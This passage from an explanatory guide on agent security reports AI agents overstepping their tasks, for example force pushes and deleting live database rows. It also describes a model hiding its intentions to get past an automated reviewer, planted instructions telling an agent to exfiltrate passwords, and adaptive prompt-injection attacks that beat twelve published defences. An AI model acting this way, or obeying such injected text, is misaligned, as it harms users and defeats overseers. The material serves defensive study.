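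Varying the prices exposes differences that equal-price tests miss. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the best-seller claim nearly every time, but it did the same for a product with a neutral factual sentence. The neutral sentence lost its advantage once its product cost about 2% more. Tresk's quote is 11% higher than Norvik's, so a sentence as strong as the best-seller claim would be enough to win Tresk the order from an assistant that behaved like GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models differ so much that it is risky to apply one model's figures to another.

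*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents choosing software tools from a directory, where each tool's provider writes its description. Adding four kinds of praise with no checkable facts raised the share of trials in which an agent picked the tool by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a verifiable specification worked no better than adding praise. Praise never made either model pick a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. But when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, such as 5 search results when the task needed 15, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51%. Wang treats these results as provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims.

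Law-abiding providers can also have a reason to add praise. Wang models their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do. If they all add it, their shares even out again and each has paid for the writing.

Sellers can also tailor honest descriptions to the agent. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave a seller's model the sales figures for eight competing products and asked it to rewrite one description without inventing features. In a quarter of the combinations of product and buying agent, a single rewrite changed sales significantly. The largest gain was 23.6 percentage points, for a phone cover.

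The same study randomised where products appeared on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much as halving its price, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset a price increase of only 17%. Buecheler and colleagues estimated that being listed first was worth no more than 3.2% for the models most sensitive to price. They compared two otherwise identical products, whereas Allouah and colleagues showed eight different ones, which may explain much of the difference.

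*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested outright deception in a market simulated at Microsoft, where customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these claims. Smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20B sent more money to the businesses that lied.

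Stronger models also favored proposals that arrived early. Every model picked the first proposal it received in 60% to 100% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer never learns whether a later one was better, so Tresk's ten-minute discount could work on a model that ignores Tresk's boasts.

### Agents that review papers

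*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also tested how wording affects models that review scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected. Six models then reviewed the versions separately and consistently favoured the confident ones. Making the English sound more or less native had a smaller effect that varied between models.

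Confidence may be relevant to a paper's quality, because readers use hedges to judge how sure the authors are. The cautious versions averaged 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident ones. The cautious versions also scored lowest, at 0.895 out of 1, on an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals. Their score rose to 0.935 after the researchers removed hedges and similar expressions. Some of the difference in reviews may therefore reflect small changes in what the papers claimed. But the evidence behind each claim stayed the same, so a reviewer who checked it should have had little reason to prefer either version.

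*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied six features of style across 4,080 rewrites of 120 papers. Greater emphasis on favourable comparisons raised the AI reviewers' overall score by 0.29 points on average, and less emphasis lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Fancier vocabulary made almost no difference. Papers with low initial scores tended to gain from rewriting and those with high scores tended to lose, so rewriting was not a reliable way to inflate a score. The rewriting models could also change captions and tables, so the effects may not be due to style alone.

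### Asking the model to be careful

Adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest safeguard, but it works poorly. Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to ignore position, but position still affected the agents' choices. Li and colleagues gave their reviewers a stricter prompt, which lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points but did not consistently reduce the effect of style. In an exploratory experiment with five models, Wang warned the agent that some tools were commercial partners. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became noticeably less likely to pick the heavily advertised tool.

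Marking the advertising itself worked better. A "Sponsored" label on the advertised tool cut its share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of Wang's five models. But someone has to know which text is advertising, and the label also lowers a sponsored tool's chances when it is the best option.

### Comparing fields instead of prose

The company could keep the sales text out of the comparison. A quarantined model like CaMeL's would copy the price, delivery date and paper weight from each quote into a form, and the assistant or an ordinary program would then compare the forms. If the company always wants the cheapest paper that meets its specification, a program can choose the supplier, and praise in the quotes can't affect how it compares them.

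Wang tested this idea on the tools with numeric limits. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool that could do the job.

| Format of the descriptions | No praise | Praise for the unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Putting information in fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise, and it worked best when the praise was also removed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the format alone made no clear difference, and all the benefit came from removing the praise. Buecheler and colleagues found that structure increased the influence of the sales sentence when it was left in. Giving Jev the product details as structured data raised the price equivalent of the best-seller claim from 2.0% to 10.8%.

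A form omits any information it has no field for. If Halden's quote mentions that its mill will close in August, the assistant won't receive this warning against a long contract. A free-text "other information" field would preserve the warning, but Tresk could fill it with praise. Suppliers also fill in the fields themselves, so a false delivery date passes through unchanged. Wang recommends that directories verify their fields but did not test this.

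### Shuffling the order

When Wang's two small models chose between identical descriptions, they picked the first one about 86% of the time. Randomising the order stops a supplier from gaining a lasting advantage by always appearing first. But it doesn't improve individual decisions, because the agent still favours whichever quote happens to come first.

The company could instead run the comparison in several orders and see whether the winner changes. Three quotes have six possible orders. An agent that always picks the first quote would choose each supplier twice, which shows that it isn't comparing them. An agent that picks Norvik in all six is at least consistent. This takes six model runs instead of one, and if the winner changes, the company still doesn't know which supplier to choose.

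Shuffling also requires all the quotes to have arrived. A rule that the assistant may not order until three suppliers have replied or a deadline has passed would defeat Tresk's ten-minute discount, though the company would occasionally miss a real bargain.

### Removing names and rhetoric

Reputation can sway a model even when the work is identical. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested AI reviewers on the same manuscript with different descriptions of its origin. Attributing the manuscript to a flagship laboratory raised its score by an average of 0.25, and attributing it to a small team lowered the score by 0.72. Hiding the origin removes this influence, as double-blind review does for human reviewers.

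For a purchase, though, the supplier's name can be useful evidence. If Tresk delivered late three times last year, the company wants that to count. It could replace the names with letters and attach its record of each supplier's past deliveries to the quote, which would keep this evidence without letting a well-known name influence the choice. A new supplier would have no record, so the company would need to decide how to treat it.

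Removing rhetoric is harder because another model has to do the rewriting, and it may change the meaning. "We expect to deliver on Monday" and "we will deliver on Monday" differ not only in tone but in what they promise. Even a truthful rewrite can affect the result. Buecheler and colleagues had a model write twelve truthful versions of one product description, and the premium that GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. The company should therefore put every quote through the same rewriting process, even those that already look neutral.

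### Consulting independent sources

None of these measures can expose a fake review, because reformatting or reordering reviews doesn't show whether they are true. The assistant has to check the review against a source the supplier doesn't control, such as the company's delivery records or a customer contacted at an address the supplier didn't provide.

An outside source then becomes a target for manipulation itself. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, a badge marking a product as the shop's "Overall Pick" raised a typical product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. If agents trust such a badge that much, sellers have a strong reason to buy, influence or forge it. Independent checks also take time, and they favour suppliers that others have already reviewed.

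A separate judge that never sees the supplier's text offers another kind of independence. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewing systems on 50 rejected papers to which the researchers had added text meant to influence the reviewer. One system's scores changed only slightly under one of two scoring methods, possibly because its final reviewer did not receive the added text. This evidence is weak, because the system also differed from the others in other ways. The final reviewer also still relied on reviews by models that had read the text.

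### Repeating the judgment on altered inputs

Based on the formula, the company could remove the suspected padding, ask again and see whether the answer changes. It doesn't know in advance which sentence is padding, but it could remove, one at a time, each sentence that contains no price, date or specification. If the assistant picks Tresk only when the sentence about leading offices is present, the clerk can decide whether that sentence should matter.

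The reviewing and shopping experiments used this method to measure models' weaknesses, but did not test it as a safeguard for real decisions. A model can give different answers to the same input, so the company would have to run each test several times to tell a real change from noise. Removing real evidence also changes the answer, which would cause false alarms. And if Tresk spreads its praise over ten sentences, removing any one of them may change nothing. Buecheler and colleagues found no sign that one kind of sales claim cancels or amplifies another, so several weak sentences could add up to a strong effect.

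### Limiting what one judgment can cost

The company can also accept that the assistant will sometimes be swayed, and limit the damage. Suppose it adds a rule that an order may cost at most 3% more than the cheapest quote that meets the specification. Norvik's quote is €1,790, so the limit is about €1,844. The monitor would block a €1,980 order with Tresk, however persuasive Tresk's quote, but allow a €1,840 order with Halden.

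Under this rule, manipulation can cost the company at most about €54 per order, or roughly €2,800 a year if it orders once a week. Because this limit follows from arithmetic, it holds for any model and any wording, provided the monitor checks the quoted prices and specifications correctly. The limit covers only price, so it doesn't protect the company from a supplier that talks the assistant into accepting late deliveries.

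A tight limit also prevents the assistant from paying more for something the company values, such as paper that jams the printers less often. A supplier could use the rule against its rivals by quoting a very low price it doesn't intend to honour, which would put every honest quote over the limit. The company could let a manager approve orders above the limit, but if the manager reads only the assistant's summary of the quotes, Tresk's praise may have influenced that summary too.

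## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

A company can require a person's approval for any action it doesn't trust an agent to take alone. R2, for example, requires a manager's approval for payments above €5,000. Approval protects the company only if the person reviewing requests notices the bad ones and refuses them. Most of the evidence on how often people catch bad requests comes from programmers, because coding agents can ask for approval dozens of times a day.

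### What makes an approval meaningful

An approval is meaningful if the approver can see what will happen, can tell a good action from a bad one, and is free to refuse. Suppose the company adds an exception to R1 that lets a manager approve a payment to an account that isn't on file. An attacker emails the assistant to say that Halden has changed banks, and the manager receives the request "Pay Halden €4,900? Allow or deny".

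This request leaves out the most important fact, the new account. The manager should see it next to the account on file, along with the email that supplied the new one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, concludes that a bare request for permission leaves the user "essentially guessing". Coding agents often show the command they want to run, but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. For the payment, ordinary software should fill in the request's details from the tool call and the supplier register, because if the assistant wrote the request, the attacker's email could influence the wording.

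The manager can't tell from even a complete request whether Halden has really changed banks. She has to check, for example by calling the number in the supplier register rather than one given in the email, which the attacker would answer.

The approver also has to be able to say no. If an invoice is due today and the only alternative to allowing the payment is to cancel the task, refusing means a late payment and an unhappy supplier. An option to hold the payment while the approver checks it would remove most of the pressure to approve.

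### Approval fatigue

People tend to examine requests less closely as they receive more of them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August.

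A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which is more informative because it shows that they do refuse some requests. But a plan is easier to judge than a command, and users lose little by rejecting one before work begins. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they consider it dangerous.

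Constant approval requests also lead people to switch the safeguard off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Of the 290 user reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions the harness had approved automatically.

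The obvious remedy is to request approval only for actions that matter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It also suggests making mistakes easy to undo, so that people don't have to catch every problem beforehand. R2 already follows this approach by exempting small payments. If the company had set the limit at €50, its manager might soon approve payments without reading them.

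### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic replaced most permission requests with a permission classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action. To compare the classifier with human approvers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

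The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Adding a human approver would have helped very little here. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked six more commands than the classifier alone, and 110 would still have gone through.

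Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with others who saw it late, and don't measure how any one tester's attention changed.

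There are good reasons to expect a smaller gap elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked on unfamiliar code in an artificial setting where mistakes had no consequences for them, whereas a manager spending her company's money has more reason to be careful. A single planted command is also weak evidence of how any one person would do over many decisions. The results also omit how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

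Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

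These percentages don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose whether to use the classifier, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in classifier sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower even if the classifier prevented nothing. The grading model could also have made mistakes. The session data and the tester study both suggest that the classifier reduces harm, but neither can show how much safer it would make a particular company.

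### How the permission classifier works

The setting that uses the classifier is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, and Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, describes the current version. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules for allowing, blocking or asking about an action. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
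2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, without further review in most cases. Developers can usually reverse a bad edit with version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. It sends most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, to the classifier. A quick check answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick check says "block", the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
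5. If the answer is still "block", the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way of doing the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls except simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed.

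The classifier also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, since injected instructions arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send the agent's passwords to an outside address for "validation", the classifier never receives the file, but it can detect that the agent is about to send passwords somewhere the user didn't mention. A separate detector scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

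Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, which made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

Without the tool results, the classifier can't check where the agent got some of the details in its actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. A similar classifier for the invoice assistant would receive the clerk's request and the account number in the payment call, but not the supplier register. It couldn't confirm that the account was the one on file, so the company would still need an ordinary program to check R1.

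### What counts as permission

Much of the classifier's job is to determine what the user has agreed to. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. It also reads "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction to make the fix.

To permit an action that the classifier would normally block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites a software project's shared history. Telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user must also name the branch (a separate line of work in the project). The permission normally covers one action. By this standard, telling the invoice assistant to "sort out Halden's payment" would not permit a change of bank account.

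Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it no longer applies. But the limit exists only as a message, so it can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee, because the harness applies such rules in every mode.

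Hard denials are for actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own. A user who wants to take such an action anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This protects against users who agree too readily, but a hard denial is weaker than a "deny" rule in one respect, because the classifier still has to recognise that a particular command would leak data.

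### What the classifier misses

Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version of the classifier in March 2026. It used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless actions. To measure misses, it used 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial data theft missed |
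|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They concluded that the classifier was much better than having no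 checks, but arguably worse than having a person carefully review every action.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode using deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

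Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the context of each action, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

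Anthropic had seen some of the attacks, which could have inflated the result. But Apollo withheld a second set from Anthropic, and on that set the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, while missing about 2% of those the old version had caught. Neither figure measures the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

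### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works in a sandbox, and most of its actions stay inside it. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the approver changes.

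Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex continued by another route, and it asked a person about the other three. OpenAI reports roughly 200 times fewer interruptions overall.

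In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than it should. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they do not expect such a system to offer firm guarantees. A model that hid its intentions could write a request that looked harmless, or cause damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

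These figures can't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because each developer tested its own product on its own cases. Anthropic did commission one direct comparison, in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products against prompt injections.

### Handing decisions back to people

Both products return some decisions to the user. Claude Code does this after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work. The user may see few of these requests in a day, which should reduce fatigue, but they may still approve them.

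In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

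Participants in one group approved each action themselves. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set rules in advance |
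|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to every participant in its group, and the participants approved 46.1% of them. An automated reviewer that refers every suspicious action to a person therefore stops only the ones that person rejects. Claude Code's classifier mostly avoids this problem because it blocks the action first and tells the agent to look for another approach.

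People who set their own rules did worst because they mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They might have behaved differently with real money at stake. The comparison between groups is also weakened because Yan assigned participants at random at first but later recruited more people only for the rule-setting group.

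Approving an action beyond the task isn't always a mistake. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have been glad it did. People in this study refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, but seven of their 18 requests were questionable, while the testers saw only one questionable request in a long session of routine commands. A manager who rarely sees a bad request is in a situation more like the testers'.

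The invoice company could follow the rule-setting group's example and settle more of the decision in advance. R2 sends large payments to a manager for approval but doesn't specify when she should refuse. The company could add a rule that nobody may approve a changed account until someone has called the supplier on the registered number.

### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

Another way to reduce requests is to identify which actions are safe under a fixed policy, so that the agent asks only about the rest. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit as autonomy, meaning how much of its consequential work an agent can do without asking a person while remaining secure.

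Their agents label data by its source, like FIDES, and ask for approval when a tool call fails the policy check. Let v be the number of such calls in one task. Kolluri and colleagues then use two measures:

- *Human-approval load:* the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- *TCR@k* (task completion rate with at most k approvals): the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k.

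Suppose the invoice assistant attempts five tasks. It completes two without asking, one with one approval and one with three approvals, and it fails the fifth. Its approval load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@3 is 80%.

Earlier tests of FIDES and CaMeL generally counted a task as failed if the policy blocked a necessary action, which corresponds to TCR@0. The undefended agents they were compared with could take any action without approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison overstates how much the defences hinder agents, because a company wouldn't let an undefended agent take consequential actions without a person's approval.

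Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may open an untrusted email unnecessarily, after which many of its actions require approval. Prudentia's planner is given each tool's policy and the current labels. Before opening hidden text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text. If a user wants the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list from an email, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

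The table shows results for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, with no attacks under way.

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only if the labels fail a policy check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2, about half of FIDES's 36.8, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, and it is meaningful only alongside the completion rate. Here, the drop in completed tasks is probably too small to explain the reduction in load.

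No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every necessary action and stop every harmful one, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do. The tests therefore measured how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would decide. Labels also protect only against outside influence. If the assistant misreads a genuine request from the clerk, the resulting payment can pass the policy check without anyone reviewing it.

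When an assistant asks for approval less often, each approval also covers more. If the manager endorses Halden's supplier guide so that the assistant can follow its formatting rules, she also endorses the new bank account on page four. If the assistant had to ask her to approve each action separately, she would have another chance to notice the account.

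## Testing safeguards against an attacker who adapts

Most of the safeguards the invoice company might buy or build come with a figure for how often attacks get past them. That figure depends on the safeguard and on how the testers counted successes, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the attacker could revise a text after it failed. In one test, 2% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, the open model trained to ignore planted instructions. In another, 96% did, although both tests used AgentDojo's simulated tasks.

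### What to count

Suppose the company tests its assistant in 40 scenarios. Each scenario has a legitimate task, such as paying Halden's latest invoice, a place where the attacker can put text, and a goal for the attack, such as a payment to a different account. The testers make 25 attempts in each scenario, or 1,000 in total, and ten succeed.

The attack success rate per attempt is 10/1,000, or 1%, regardless of which scenarios the successes came from. The attack success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If all ten successes came from the same scenario, this rate is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the company could stop using the assistant for that one risky task. If they came from ten different scenarios, the rate is 10/40, or 25%, and the company has a general problem.

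The rate per scenario depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, so it means little without the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues therefore report the attack resistance rate after k attempts:

ARR@k = (scenarios in which the first k attempts all fail) / (all scenarios)

This number can only fall as k grows. Subtracting it from 100% gives the attack success rate per scenario after k attempts.

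He and colleagues define two further measures of whether the agent still does its job. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task. A safeguard that stops attacks only by ending the task scores low on utility under attack. Attack success and utility under attack can add up to more than 100%, because an assistant that pays both Halden and the thief has completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

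### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each email has a 1% chance of working, sending 100 gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Sending 300 raises that to 95%.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for a single attempt.

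| Attempts | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In the hardest ones, the hundredth attempt has little more chance of succeeding than the first. In an extreme case, a 1% average success rate could come from one scenario in a hundred where the attack always succeeds and 99 where it never does, so extra attempts would make no difference. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, raises the success rate. Testers therefore have to measure resistance after 100 attempts, because they can't calculate it from the result of one.

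### The fixed benchmarks

The AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP benchmarks use attack texts that their designers wrote in advance. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, test agents that call tools, while WASP tests agents that browse the web. At the end of each AgentDojo run, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. InjecAgent sorts its attacks by the type of harm.

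According to Kurakin and colleagues, the attacks in all three almost never worked on frontier models by autumn 2025. Part of the reason is that the texts never change, so developers can train models and detectors on them or similar ones. Static benchmarks also still include attacks devised for older generations of models, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*. Many of the attacks have openly malicious goals, which a model can refuse without considering who gave the instruction.

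A near-zero score on such a benchmark therefore shows only that the model resists those particular texts. Kurakin and colleagues reused 80 of AgentDojo's scenarios to test Gemini 3.6 Flash, with all of Google's additional defences switched on, against an attacker that could revise its text. This attacker succeeded in six scenarios within 25 queries to the model. An adaptive attack from Prompt Siren, a publicly available toolkit, succeeded in two. Six out of 80 is a low rate, but an attacker trying to steal money may need to succeed only once.

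### Twelve published defences

By May 2025, Google DeepMind was testing its own models against attacks that adapt, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. But researchers who proposed new defences still mostly tested them against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of those defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

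The researchers' automated attacks all worked as a loop. A program proposed some texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best ones to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. Another version trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, and a third used the defended model's internal calculations. There was also an online contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

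The table shows the success rates of automated attacks on the nine defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Type | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | wording in the prompt | above 95% |
| StruQ | training | 100% of cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | detector | 71% |
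| MELON | comparison with a hidden second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. A tenth defence against injection, Data Sentinel, hides a secret test question from the attacker. The researchers still got the defended model to perform the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly protect against jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

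These rates do not predict how often a thief would defeat the same defences at the invoice company. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether anyone could break each defence at all, so they put no tight limit on computing power. When they attacked the detectors, the program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider sending emails would not normally see. They also used different tasks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. The study does show that the original near-zero figures were almost useless for predicting resistance to a determined attacker.

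In 2025, people were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in 100%. A test that uses only an automated attacker can therefore miss attacks that a person would find.

All twelve defences relied on a model to recognise hostile text or to keep to its task despite it. None was a monitor with fixed rules or a system that tracks where data came from. The study is strong evidence against relying on a model alone, but it doesn't show whether a program that compares two account numbers will reject a mismatch.

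### How much adapting adds

He and colleagues measured the same effect in June 2026 on two small open models. They tested prompting, detectors, hidden second runs and training on AgentDojo, first against fixed attacks and then against six adaptive methods that revise the attack text. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones with Qwen3-4B, and it rose by 11.5 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B.

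He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so they ran those on only 40 cases, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If the agents were already easier to attack in those 40 cases, some of the increase was not caused by adaptation. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have separated the two effects.

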